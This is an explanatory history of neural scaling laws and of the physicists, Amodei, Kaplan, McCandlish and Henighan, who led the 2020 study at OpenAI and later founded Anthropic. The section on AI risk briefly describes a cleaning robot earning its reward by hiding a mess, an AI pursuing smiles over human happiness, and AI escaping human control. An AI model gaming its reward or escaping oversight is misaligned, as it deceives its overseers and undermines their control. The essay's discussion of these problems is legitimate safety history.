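# Physicists at OpenAI and Anthropic and the Discovery of Neural Scaling Laws

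## Scaling laws and the physicists who worked on them

Neural scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. They became central to artificial intelligence through work that a small group did between 2018 and 2021, mostly at OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco. The group studied language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. The two researchers who led the main study, released in January 2020, had doctorates in theoretical physics. Several members of the group then helped build GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than OpenAI's previous one, and later founded a rival company, Anthropic.

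### What a scaling law measures

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the study at the center of this history, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of web pages held about 16 billion words, or about 23 billion tokens, which is 1.4 tokens per word.

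Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count is the model's size. Training consists of repeatedly showing the network real text and slightly adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The models in the 2020 study ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Kaplan and colleagues excluded from this count the parameters that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them.

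The loss is the average penalty on a model's predictions. For a single prediction, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The loss can never fall to zero on real text, because no reader could guess every next word, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to flatten before reaching zero. A lower loss means that a model predicts text better, but doesn't by itself establish that the model is better at arithmetic or programming.

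Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, make the prediction, and about four work out how each parameter should change. The standard training run in the 2020 study covered 131 billion tokens, so the model processed each page several times. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that run takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or two weeks on a machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second.

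The last term is the power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in a model's size multiplies its loss by 0.8:

| Parameters | Loss | Logarithm of parameters (base 10) | Logarithm of loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.00 | 6 | 0.699 |
| 10 million | 4.00 | 7 | 0.602 |
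| 100 million | 3.20 | 8 | 0.505 |
| 1 billion | 2.56 | 9 | 0.408 |

The loss falls by less each time, by 1.00, then 0.80, then 0.64, so plotting it directly gives a curve that flattens. The two columns of logarithms give a straight line, because each increase of 1 in the logarithm of size comes with the same drop of 0.097 in the logarithm of loss. Logarithmic axes plot those two columns. In symbols, if the loss *L* depends on the size *N* as *L* = *aN*<sup>−α</sup>, then log *L* = log *a* − α log *N*, which is the equation of a line with slope −α.

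The straight line makes a power law useful for budgeting. A laboratory that has trained the three smaller models in the table can extend the line through their results to predict the loss of the fourth before paying to train it. Progress along the line is slow. In the real measurements, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, and at that rate a model would have to grow about nine thousand times larger to halve its loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the fitted exponents as a case of diminishing returns.

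Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its parameters, training data and training compute, as long as neither of the other two factors is limiting. They found that details such as the network's depth and width hardly matter by comparison. They also concluded that a laboratory with a growing compute budget should use most of it to train larger models, add comparatively little data, and stop training well before the loss levels off. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, overturned this advice and called for much more data.

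The word "law" overstates the status of these formulas, which are fits to measurements. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), nobody has yet established why the loss should follow a power law. The same paper credits the 2020 paper with the first systematic observation of the pattern in language models across size, data and compute together, but notes that earlier studies had already pointed to predictable scaling in other tasks.

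### Four physicists, two of them theorists

At least four of the paper's ten authors had doctorates in physics, including both leaders of the project and the manager who guided it.

| Person | Training | Entry into AI | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Physics, Stanford; doctorate in physics, Princeton, on the biophysics of neural circuits | Baidu (2014), Google Brain (2015), OpenAI (2016) | Guided the 2020 study; later chief executive of Anthropic |
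| Jared Kaplan | Physics and mathematics, Stanford; doctorate, Harvard, on holography; professor at Johns Hopkins | Co-author with OpenAI staff (2018), researcher there (2019) | Co-led the study; later chief science officer of Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Physics and mathematics, Brandeis; doctorate, Stanford, on holography | OpenAI (2018) | Co-led the study; later chief architect of Anthropic |
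| Tom Henighan | Engineering physics, Ohio State; doctorate in physics, Stanford, on X-ray experiments | Beehive AI, then OpenAI | Ran comparison experiments; later an early employee of Anthropic |

Kaplan and McCandlish both worked on holography, the proposal that a theory of gravity inside a region of space is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on the region's boundary. Kaplan's Harvard thesis was *Aspects of Holography*, and he had spent fifteen years as an academic theorist before the move, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. McCandlish finished *Depth Perception in Holography* at Stanford in 2017 under Eva Silverstein, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Samuel Russel McCandlish*. *Samuel Russel McCandlish* (McCandlish, 2012), a short profile from the start of his doctorate, lists string theory and the cosmology of the early universe among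 his interests, along with an earlier project on active matter, in which large numbers of self-propelled particles produce collective behavior that no single particle shows.

Amodei is harder to classify because his doctorate was in physics but his research was in neuroscience, and accounts of his education differ. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) says he studied physics at Princeton and switched to biology after his father's death in 2006. In an interview with the investor Anjney Midha, published as Amodei and Midha (2023) in *Improving AI*, Amodei said he studied physics as an undergraduate and neuroscience as a graduate student, choosing neuroscience because a brain was the nearest thing to an intelligence that he could study. The Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD* resolves most of these differences. He took his first degree at Stanford and his doctorate in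 physics at Princeton, with a thesis on the collective behavior of neural circuits. For that work, he applied statistical mechanics, the mathematics of very many interacting parts, to groups of neurons and built devices to record from them.

Tom Henighan was an experimental physicist. According to his homepage, he completed a doctorate in 2016, for which he used X-ray laser pulses to track the vibrations of atoms in crystals. Before that, he had worked on magnetic tweezers, instruments that pull on single molecules of DNA.

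Only two of the four, Kaplan and McCandlish, fit the common description of the group as theoretical physicists. Any argument that the scaling laws grew out of the habits of theoretical physics has to rest mainly on them, with Amodei as a partial case. Henighan's training would instead support an argument that the laws grew out of the habit of careful measurement.

### OpenAI's founders and the colleagues from other fields

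Three of the researchers and investors who founded OpenAI in December 2015 had physics degrees, but none had a doctorate in physics. Elon Musk took bachelor's degrees in physics and economics at the University of Pennsylvania. John Schulman studied physics at Caltech before taking a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. Andrej Karpathy studied computer science and physics at Toronto, then took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford.

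Staff who joined OpenAI after its founding led the scaling-law work. Amodei, by his own account one of the first to join, came in 2016, McCandlish in 2018 and Kaplan in 2019. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) has ten authors, none of them a founder of OpenAI. Karpathy had left for Tesla in 2017 and Musk had left the board in early 2018, before most of the measurements began. Of the founders, Schulman has the best claim to a share in the work. Henighan's publication list shows him as a co-author of the follow-up study later in 2020, which found similar laws for images, video and mathematical problems.

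The physicists worked with others, and the 2020 paper lists who contributed what. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Amodei gave guidance throughout. Henighan ran the experiments on LSTMs, an older kind of network, for comparison with the Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models. Fitting a scaling law requires dozens of comparable training runs, which were practical only because Alec Radford, Tom Brown, Rewon Child and Scott Gray wrote fast Transformer code. Radford also prepared the text datasets with Jeffrey Wu and Benjamin Chess.

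Four colleagues without physics doctorates matter most to the rest of the history:

- Radford, who has no doctorate, was the main researcher behind the first GPT models, whose design the scaling study took over.
- Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, had a doctorate in computer science from Toronto. He is an author of the GPT-3 paper, though not of the scaling-law paper.
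- Brown studied computer science and brain science at MIT and became the first author of the GPT-3 paper.
- Chris Olah left university without a degree. He works on interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a trained network, and Amodei has called him one of the first to attempt it in a systematic way.

### How many of Anthropic's founders were physicists

Amodei and colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. In the 2023 interview, Midha, who had known the company from its beginnings, said that four of its first seven co-founders had physics backgrounds, but only three did.

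Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, lists Anthropic's seven founders as Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Brown, Jack Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. It reports that three of them have doctorates, one is a former journalist and one dropped out of university. Dario Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish have the doctorates, all in physics. Clark is the former journalist, and Olah is the dropout. The Week reports that Daniela Amodei studied English literature. Brown studied computing and the brain.

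The number does not fit other lists of founders either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the company's filing for its stock-market listing lists seven. Contrary Research adds an eighth, Benjamin Mann, who came from computer science, and this lowers the share of physicists to three of eight. Midha may have been thinking of Henighan, who has a physics doctorate and calls himself one of Anthropic's first employees, but that is a guess. Amodei did not repeat the figure in his answer and said only that "several" of the co-founders were physicists.

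Three physicists among seven founders is still a high proportion for an AI company, and the three held the posts that set its research direction. But this is weak evidence about physicists in general, because the founders had already worked together at OpenAI, and two of the physicists, Amodei and Kaplan, had been friends since their student years.

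## How they moved from physics into AI

Amodei was the first of the four physicists to take a job in AI, in 2014. McCandlish and Kaplan, the two theorists, joined OpenAI in 2018 and 2019 respectively, and Henighan arrived in July 2019 after a spell at a smaller company. Amodei and Kaplan have both explained their moves in public several times, usually long afterward. The evidence for McCandlish and Henighan is mostly dates, job titles and a remark by Kaplan.

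### Amodei's route, 2003 to 2016

Amodei began college at Caltech, where he was still writing for the student newspaper in March 2003, then transferred to Stanford and finished his physics degree there. In the 2023 interview with Amodei and Midha, he traced his interest in AI to the end of that degree. He had been looking closely at Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and reading Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who extended such trends to predict machines as intelligent as people. But he didn't know how to work on AI, and he wasn't excited by the favored method of the time, the support vector machine, which sorts examples into categories by fitting a boundary between them. He chose neuroscience instead.

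Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, puts more weight on another reason, the death of Amodei's father from a rare illness in 2006. As a graduate student at Princeton, Amodei gave up theoretical physics to work on disease. Within four years of his father's death, a new treatment let doctors cure 95 percent of cases of the illness, which had killed half its patients.

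The work Amodei took up fit both reasons. He joined Michael Berry's laboratory, which studied the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina is one of the few places where a researcher can hope to record from a complete population of nerve cells and learn what each one does. He found the existing instruments inadequate and helped invent a better sensor.

The earliest of Amodei's accounts is a July 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), given about a year after he joined OpenAI. Amodei said that he had wanted to understand intelligence by understanding the brain. By the end of his doctorate and a short postdoctoral job, AI had started to work, and building parts of an intelligence looked like a better way to understand it than studying "the messiness of the brain". He also said that curing a disease was a fine thing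 to do, but that AI felt closer to the root of problems. The medical motive therefore has some support from before his success, although he said much less about it in 2017 than in 2025.

In his postdoctoral job at Stanford's medical school, Amodei used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to study networks of proteins in cells and to look for signs of cancer. He told Big Technology that the biology seemed "beyond human scale" and would need hundreds or thousands of researchers, and that AI was the only technology he could see that might fill the gap. On a podcast in 2026, according to NDTV, he said he had begun to despair of humans ever understanding biology, and that he saw a possible way out in AlexNet, a neural network that beat older methods of image recognition by a wide margin in 2012.

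In the 2023 interview he placed AlexNet near the end of graduate school, but he won a prize for his finished thesis in 2011, so it more likely came during his postdoctoral years. That also fits what he told Wiblin, that he had done no machine learning until he was 28 or 29, which would have been between 2011 and 2013.

Amodei got his first job in AI through Andrew Ng, a well-known researcher whom the Chinese search company Baidu had given a budget of $100 million. Ng contacted Amodei, who then applied. The team was unsure about the application because his background looked like biology to them. Greg Diamos, an early member, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford, decided he must be an extremely good programmer and urged the others to hire him. Amodei worked on speech recognition at Baidu from November 2014 to October 2015, and there he first saw how smoothly results improved as models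 grew.

As the Baidu group was breaking up, Elon Musk invited Amodei to the dinner in Menlo Park that led to OpenAI. Amodei had doubts about such a new organization and instead joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He left after ten months and joined OpenAI around July 2016, less than two years after starting at Baidu.

### Kaplan and McCandlish

Kaplan got much further in physics before he left it. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a June 2025 talk to startup founders, he said that his mother wrote science fiction and that he took up physics to find out whether anyone could build a faster-than-light drive. He worked on the physics of the Large Hadron Collider, then on cosmology, then on string theory. According to Wikipedia's *Jared Kaplan*, he did postdoctoral work at Stanford and at SLAC, the particle accelerator laboratory next to it, and became a professor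 at Johns Hopkins in 2012.

Along the way he became "a little bit frustrated, a little bit bored", because he felt physics was not advancing quickly enough. Friends told him AI was becoming important, but he did not believe them, because researchers had been working on it for fifty years. The AI he remembered from his student days, between 2005 and 2009, was support vector machines. Amodei had found the same method uninspiring a few years earlier.

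*Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's filmed conversation among its founders, contains the fullest account of how Kaplan changed his mind. Asked why he worked on AI, he said he had been doing physics for a long time, got bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Another founder had thought that Amodei pitched him on it. Amodei said he had never made an explicit pitch, but had kept showing Kaplan results from AI models and pointing out that they applied generally, not to only one thing. After seeing enough of them, Kaplan agreed.

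Kaplan recalled in the film that he had been a professor for about six years when he started working on AI, which suggests 2018, the year he first published with OpenAI staff. In the 2025 talk he said he had worked on AI for about six years, which suggests 2019, when he became a researcher at OpenAI. Both dates make sense if he began as an outside collaborator and increased his commitment later. He did not have to give up his tenured post to try AI, so he took a smaller risk than a postdoctoral researcher who leaves the academic job market. The Hertz Foundation lists him as both an Anthropic employee and an associate professor at Johns Hopkins, where it says he has taught courses on the foundations of deep learning.

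McCandlish finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2017 and then became a postdoctoral fellow at Boston University, according to The Org's *Sam McCandlish*. There he worked on the Simons Bootstrap Collaboration, a project to work out the properties of quantum theories from consistency requirements alone. In 2018 he joined OpenAI, where he became a research lead on the safety team and built a group to study the science and scaling of machine learning.

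"I think I helped recruit Sam," Kaplan says in the film. Both had written theses on holography. Kaplan was not yet on OpenAI's staff in 2018, so if he remembers correctly, he helped as an outside collaborator.

### Henighan's route through coursework

Henighan taught himself much of the field, and he lists his projects on his homepage. The first was for a machine-learning course that he took at Stanford in 2015, while still working on his physics doctorate. He and a classmate built a model to predict the votes of members of Congress from their party and campaign contributions. He took two more courses in 2017. For one, he designed a network that answers questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the course staff picked out his poster as outstanding. For the other, he wrote a program that repaints a photograph in the styles of several paintings at once.

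Henighan then took up weekend projects. In 2018 he put a handwritten-digit recognizer on a web page. In 2019 he wrote a program that learned to play blackjack. He then worked through OpenAI's introductory materials on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good outcomes, and trained a simulated animal to run. During this period he also worked as an engineer at Beehive AI. He was on OpenAI's safety team from July 2019 until January 2021, when he moved to Anthropic.

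None of this identifies a friend who brought him in. In *Building Anthropic*, one founder recalls that a colleague's goal had been to get "Tom" to come back, but doesn't give a surname. Tom Brown and Tom Henighan both worked in the group, so the remark cannot establish how either was recruited.

His preparation closely matches the advice Amodei was giving at the time. Amodei told Wiblin that anyone who wanted to enter the field from outside should take a model from a recent paper, code it, get it to work quickly and then do the same with another. The exercise tested both ability and taste, because people who found it painful would not enjoy the research.

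### Reasons for leaving and reasons for choosing AI

By both his own account and Amodei's, Kaplan left physics for AI when he did because of the field's results. Boredom had made him open to leaving, but he had been restless for some time, and his friends' enthusiasm for AI had not persuaded him. In *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan*, an interview released by Nature and Science Podcast in 2023, he first gave a more philosophical reason, that the nature of the universe and of intelligence may be the two most interesting questions anyone can ask. He then said he mostly cared because neural networks had made dramatic progress over the previous ten years.

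Amodei, too, had separate reasons for leaving academic biology and entering AI. Biology had come to seem too complicated for people to understand unaided, and academic life did not suit him well. Berry told Big Technology that Amodei was the most talented graduate student he had ever had, but that his interest in technology and teamwork fit poorly with a system built to reward individual achievement. AlexNet, companies with money to spend on computing, and a long-standing curiosity about intelligence drew him to AI. Worry about the dangers of AI also played a part, more clearly for some of the group than for others.

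Most of this testimony, with the main exception of the 2017 interview, comes from people looking back after their gamble had succeeded. Their success may have made the decisions look more deliberate than they were. The film is also a company's account of itself.

It is also the best source on how easy the field was to enter. Amodei said that OpenAI, which then had about 55 employees, did not much care whether applicants had a doctorate, and that Google sometimes required one but did not mind in which subject. A 17-year-old could start at home with a graphics processor costing about a thousand dollars. In string theory, by contrast, a newcomer needs years of study before reaching an open problem.

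Still, getting into AI was not equally easy for everyone. Amodei called a doctorate in machine learning the most natural way in, and said that OpenAI hired many people from the doctoral programs of professors it knew. He also said that the field had "lots of hidden knowledge" that researchers shared with one another but found hard to put into papers. A newcomer with a friend at a lab could pick up that knowledge in conversation. Kaplan was friends with Amodei, and said in 2025 that he had been very lucky to know the right people.

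### Recruitment through friends

| Person | Joined OpenAI | Reported personal tie |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | About July 2016 | His sister had introduced him to Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI |
| Sam McCandlish | 2018 | Kaplan thinks that he helped recruit him |
| Jared Kaplan | 2019 | Amodei, a friend since their student years, showed him results |
| Tom Henighan | July 2019 | None reported |

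The first of these ties came from outside physics. Daniela Amodei had worked under Brockman at Stripe, a payments company. She recalls in *Building Anthropic* that when he was starting OpenAI, she told him he would be lucky to get her brother, the smartest person she knew. She later joined OpenAI herself.

Amodei and Kaplan became friends several years before OpenAI was founded, though it is less certain how they met. Both held the Hertz Fellowship, an American award for doctoral students in science and engineering, Kaplan from 2005 and Amodei from 2007. Amodei has said that the fellowship helped open doors at every point in his career. It may have introduced them, or they may have met earlier at Stanford, where both took their first degrees. Amodei probably transferred there from Caltech before Kaplan left for Harvard. In the film, Kaplan remembers spending time with Amodei in graduate school,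 when Amodei had a plan he called something like "Project Vannevar" for doing science in a way that would advance the public good. They were then at universities more than two hundred miles apart, so the fellowship may have helped them keep in touch.

Stanford is the only institution all four physicists had in common. Amodei and Kaplan studied there and returned as postdoctoral researchers, and McCandlish and Henighan earned their doctorates there. Chris Olah says in the film that he met Amodei and Kaplan when he was 19, on his first visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, while both were postdocs. Amodei and Kaplan were both postdocs only in about 2011 and 2012. A few years later, Olah and Amodei had neighboring desks at Google Brain.

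The circle was small, and some of its members were also connected by housing and family. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making foundation, explained why it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and his colleague Paul Christiano advised the foundation and lived in the same house as its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant.

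These ties make it hard to estimate what would have happened without a particular person. If Amodei had stayed in biology, Kaplan would have lost the friend whose evidence convinced him, and McCandlish might have lost the person who helped recruit him. The 2020 study would then have been without both its leaders and the manager who guided it. An estimate that removes only Amodei is therefore likely to understate his importance.

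By the same reasoning, Kaplan's absence would have had a smaller effect, because Amodei would still have been at OpenAI, with a growing team and a habit of persuading scientists to change fields. Losing Henighan would have meant losing one skilled experimenter and, on present evidence, nobody else.

It is harder to judge how far the chain would have broken. Kaplan says that many of his friends were telling him about AI, and the results were becoming more impressive every year, so he might have moved into the field later anyway. McCandlish was a recent Stanford graduate in a short-term job at a time when AI laboratories were hiring, and he might have moved into AI on his own, as Henighan seems to have done. Arriving later could still have mattered, because the main measurements were finished by January 2020.

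### Anthropic's deliberate hiring of physicists

The recruitment of physicists, which had begun among friends, became a policy at Anthropic. Midha said in the 2023 interview that the company had strongly favored physicists in its early days. He recalled that Amodei believed enough physicists and a few infrastructure engineers in one room could outdo larger and richer teams.

Amodei defended the policy by arguing that in fields that are very young or changing very fast, such as AI, a talented generalist can often outperform people with long experience, whose prior knowledge may even hold them back. He contrasted these with fields such as biology, which have built up so much knowledge that nobody is likely to do Nobel-level work after six months. Because several of the founders were physicists, they saw physics as one pool of people with a great deal of raw talent and little experience of AI.

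His own career supports part of the argument. The Baidu team nearly passed him over when he applied from biology, and within six years he was directing OpenAI's largest language-model project. Kaplan has suggested that experience might be a handicap. In his account, AI researchers avoided ambitious claims because they remembered earlier decades when their field had promised too much and lost its reputation, a "collective trauma" that physicists did not share.

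But the argument applies to talented outsiders of any kind, and physics is only a convenient place to find them. By this reasoning, equally able mathematicians, economists or self-taught programmers would do just as well. Whether physicists' particular skills helped with the scaling laws is a separate question. Some of the work also did depend on experience, as the engineers in Midha's recollection show. The advantage of outsiders should shrink as AI accumulates knowledge, and Amodei said in 2023 that the field was still young only "to some extent".

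He also said that the policy had generally worked and that "we have statistics on it." He gave no numbers, and did not say what the statistics measured or with whom they compared the physicists. The comparison would be hard to interpret even with the figures. If Anthropic's physicists did better on average than its other researchers, the reason might be that physics is good preparation for AI, or that the company demanded more from applicants with no record in the field and so hired only exceptional physicists. Telling these explanations apart would require information about the applicants it turned down, or at least about how its interviewers scored physicists and others before hiring them.

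Henighan, who started in January 2021, calls himself one of the first employees. Yuntao Bai, another early hire, came from theoretical high-energy physics and had held a postdoctoral fellowship in the field at Caltech, according to LLMpeople's *Yuntao Bai*. He was a lead author of Anthropic's first alignment paper, in 2021, and the first author of its second, in 2022, which used human feedback to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless.

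Physicists kept moving to Anthropic after it had grown large. Shunyu Yao took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford and left a postdoctoral job at Berkeley for Anthropic, where he worked on reinforcement learning for Claude 3.7, released in February 2025. Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, praised theoretical physics as training but said he had left mostly to find a direction with more chances for young people. Kaplan, who had a permanent post, complained about the pace of discovery. For a postdoctoral researcher, the shortage of opportunities may be the more pressing reason to leave. Yao resigned from Anthropic in September 2025 and went to Google DeepMind, so at least one rival was also willing to hire a physicist with about a year's experience in AI.

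## What part concern about AI risk played

Anthropic says it exists to make AI safe, and its founders tend to describe their earlier work at OpenAI in similar terms. Their account combines three claims about the role of concern about AI risk, the worry that very capable AI could escape human control and do catastrophic harm. The claims are that this concern brought them into the field, decided which part of it they worked in, and was their reason for making language models larger.

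The best evidence that concern about AI risk influenced the physicists is about where they worked. It may also help explain why Amodei entered the field, but there is little sign that it drew in Kaplan, McCandlish or Henighan. The claim that they pursued scaling because of this concern is based on a few remarks by Amodei to a journalist and on recollections from years later, and a former OpenAI researcher has attacked the claim as rationalization.

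### Amodei and AI risk before his first AI job

Amodei was arguing about the dangers of AI more than a year before he had a job in the field. On October 27, 2013, while he was a biophysics postdoc at Stanford, he joined a long conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This small organization hoped to solve the theoretical problems of building a safe superintelligent AI before anyone built a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, and Luke Muehlhauser, its director, defended the strategy against Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements and an edited transcript, in which Karnofsky opens by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed to them.

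Amodei was on the less worried side. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces because it pursues those instead of human happiness. Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible. Amodei also doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained neural networks whose inner workings nobody understood. But he agreed that an error in a system that rewrites itself could change the system's purpose. He thought an AI that only answers questions was fairly plausible, and that people could examine its internal state without too much difficulty.

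This is good evidence that Amodei's interest came early, because MIRI published it within three months, when he had no AI company to promote. It is weaker evidence that fear drove him into the field, because he had other reasons for leaving biology and the success of neural networks attracted him. A commenter on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, recalled that when Amodei first got excited about machine learning, he was staying up late to code and said something like he might be really good at it.

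### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagreed in 2013 about how to get other people to work on AI safety. Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get them to do useful work, and that academics needed only a plain-English description of a problem because they knew how to turn it into mathematics themselves. Yudkowsky thought it was harder, and that MIRI would have to half-solve a problem before anyone outside could take it on.

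"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came out in June 2016, looks like a test of Amodei's side of that argument. He wrote it at Google with Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano, Schulman and one other colleague. The paper sets out five ways a machine-learning system can go wrong without being superintelligent, with a cleaning robot as the main example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or earn its reward by hiding a mess instead of cleaning it up. It might need more supervision than a busy person can give. It might also try something harmful while it explores, or fail in a building unlike the ones it trained in.

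In Anthropic's film, Amodei says that people usually discussed AI safety abstractly and that he and Olah wanted to connect it to the machine learning of the time. He also jokes that he wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to avoid another project. The next speaker, evidently Olah, calls the paper almost a political project. He talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it, and the group looked for credible authors at several institutions. He doesn't think the list of problems has held up well, but still considers the paper important for persuading people that the subject was real.

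People concerned about long-term AI risk had to persuade others to discuss it. In an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn (2016) reported that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

A year later, Amodei explained his view of the danger to a blogger, who published a summary as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). In his account, an intelligent system predicts what will happen, acts on its predictions and pursues goals. Researchers had focused mostly on prediction and action, because in many problems, such as winning at Go, the goal is easy to state. If prediction and action advanced much further than the ability to specify complicated goals, people might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) with too little practice at telling it what they wanted. Amodei therefore wanted more work on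 goals immediately. He expected companies to do too little of it, because safety research brings more benefit in the long run than in the short run.

Amodei was doing this work himself at the time. The speaker biography for Microsoft Research's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*, which dates from his years at OpenAI, says that he led safety research there and that his team worked on involving people in training AI agents, letting agents explore without doing harm, and interpretability. The paper, the blogger's summary and the biography all date from the period. Together they make a strong case that concern about risk shaped his choice of work after 2015, since he already had a record in speech recognition and could have continued with it.

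### Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan

Concern about AI risk does not seem to have prompted Kaplan's move into AI. He has cited his friends, boredom with physics, and curiosity about intelligence as reasons, but not danger. He did hear about the dangers early. In the film he recalls talking to Amodei about "Concrete Problems", and he suspects that the field's fear of ambitious ideas also kept researchers from talking about safety. He says a person has to believe that AI could become really powerful before they can care about safety.

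If he is right, excitement and worry are hard to separate, because both depend on the same belief. The results that Amodei kept showing him could have persuaded him both that AI was worth working on and that it might be dangerous. But the description of those results in the film comes from Amodei, who mentions only how general they were.

McCandlish has said very little in public about his motives. The closest thing to an account of them is a story in the film that is probably his. Shortly before he began working with Amodei, the speaker visited the office and asked to hear everything about AI. He thinks Amodei explained the "big blob of compute", Amodei's name for the idea that simple networks become generally capable when made much larger, and probably compared the number of parameters in a model with the number of neurons in a brain. The speaker left thinking that "this stuff is much more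 serious than I realized."

A machine-made transcript of Anthropic's film attributes this story to the person who answers when Kaplan mentions recruiting "Sam", presumably McCandlish, but the transcript sometimes labels the wrong speaker. Even if McCandlish did tell the story, "serious" could mean dangerous or simply important, and he remembers hearing only about how capable AI might become.

Henighan appears to have made no statement on the subject. He and McCandlish both belonged to OpenAI's safety team, but this is weaker evidence than usual that they cared about safety, because the scaling research took place in that team. A physicist interested only in measuring how neural networks improve would also have had good reason to join it.

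The clearest account of someone entering AI to work on safety comes from a founder who was not a physicist, probably Tom Brown. In the film he says that in 2016 he wanted to help with AI safety but did not think he was good enough at mathematics. Some people he consulted told him he would have to be excellent at decision theory, and others doubted that powerful AI was coming. He was undecided for six months, then joined OpenAI after its staff told him he could contribute to safety as an engineer. This is also a recollection, but no comparable story about Kaplan, McCandlish or Henighan has come out.

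Another founder says that people often join Anthropic out of scientific curiosity and become convinced of the need for safety as they watch AI progress. Kaplan's account of himself fits this pattern better than the idea that worry about AI risk came first.

### The safety team's two arguments for scaling

In the film, one of the founders, apparently Olah, says the scaling work belonged to the safety team that Amodei had started because the team thought forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and the safety problem seriously. Many researchers dismissed long-term risk because they did not expect powerful AI any time soon. A formula that predicted how fast models would improve could change their minds about the timing and give them more reason to work on the dangers.

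The argument is a good reason to measure how models improve, but a poor reason to build the largest model possible. None of the models in the 2020 study was larger than GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. A team that only wanted to warn people could have published those results and stopped. A forecast that alarms one reader can also help a company estimate how much improvement it can buy. The founder made his remark years after the work, so it can't establish what the team thought in 2018.

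The other argument was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and some evidence from the time supports it. In 2017 Amodei, Christiano and colleagues had trained AI agents by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. A second model learned to predict those judgments, so people had to judge only the pairs it was most uncertain about. This worked for simple tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. But people cannot easily express their views on honesty or fairness by choosing between clips of a robot, so an AI would have to understand language to learn those views.

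Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", according to a passage of her book *Empire of AI* that Ngo quotes. He also told her that since nobody knew what AGI would look like, OpenAI was looking for systems to practice on that presented some of the same difficulties as AGI. Hao published these remarks years later, but he made the first of them before GPT-3 existed.

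Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, recalls in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* that the team struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. In the film, a speaker who is probably Kaplan says the group had worried that a powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people. This was a related reason to work on language models, which would have to learn much of what people leave unsaid.

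Amodei goes further in the film and calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up". That is too strong as a description of OpenAI, because Radford and Sutskever had started the GPT series for their own reasons. The founder who brings up forecasting does so right after Amodei's remark. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

It is also unclear how large a model the RLHF argument called for. In 2022 OpenAI reported on InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained with human feedback. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger that had not had this training. Beth Barnes, who works on evaluating AI, has said that the result probably flatters InstructGPT, because OpenAI had trained it to please the same raters. Amodei couldn't have known this in 2019.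 But the argument set no limit on size, since he could take any failure to follow instructions as a reason to build a larger model.

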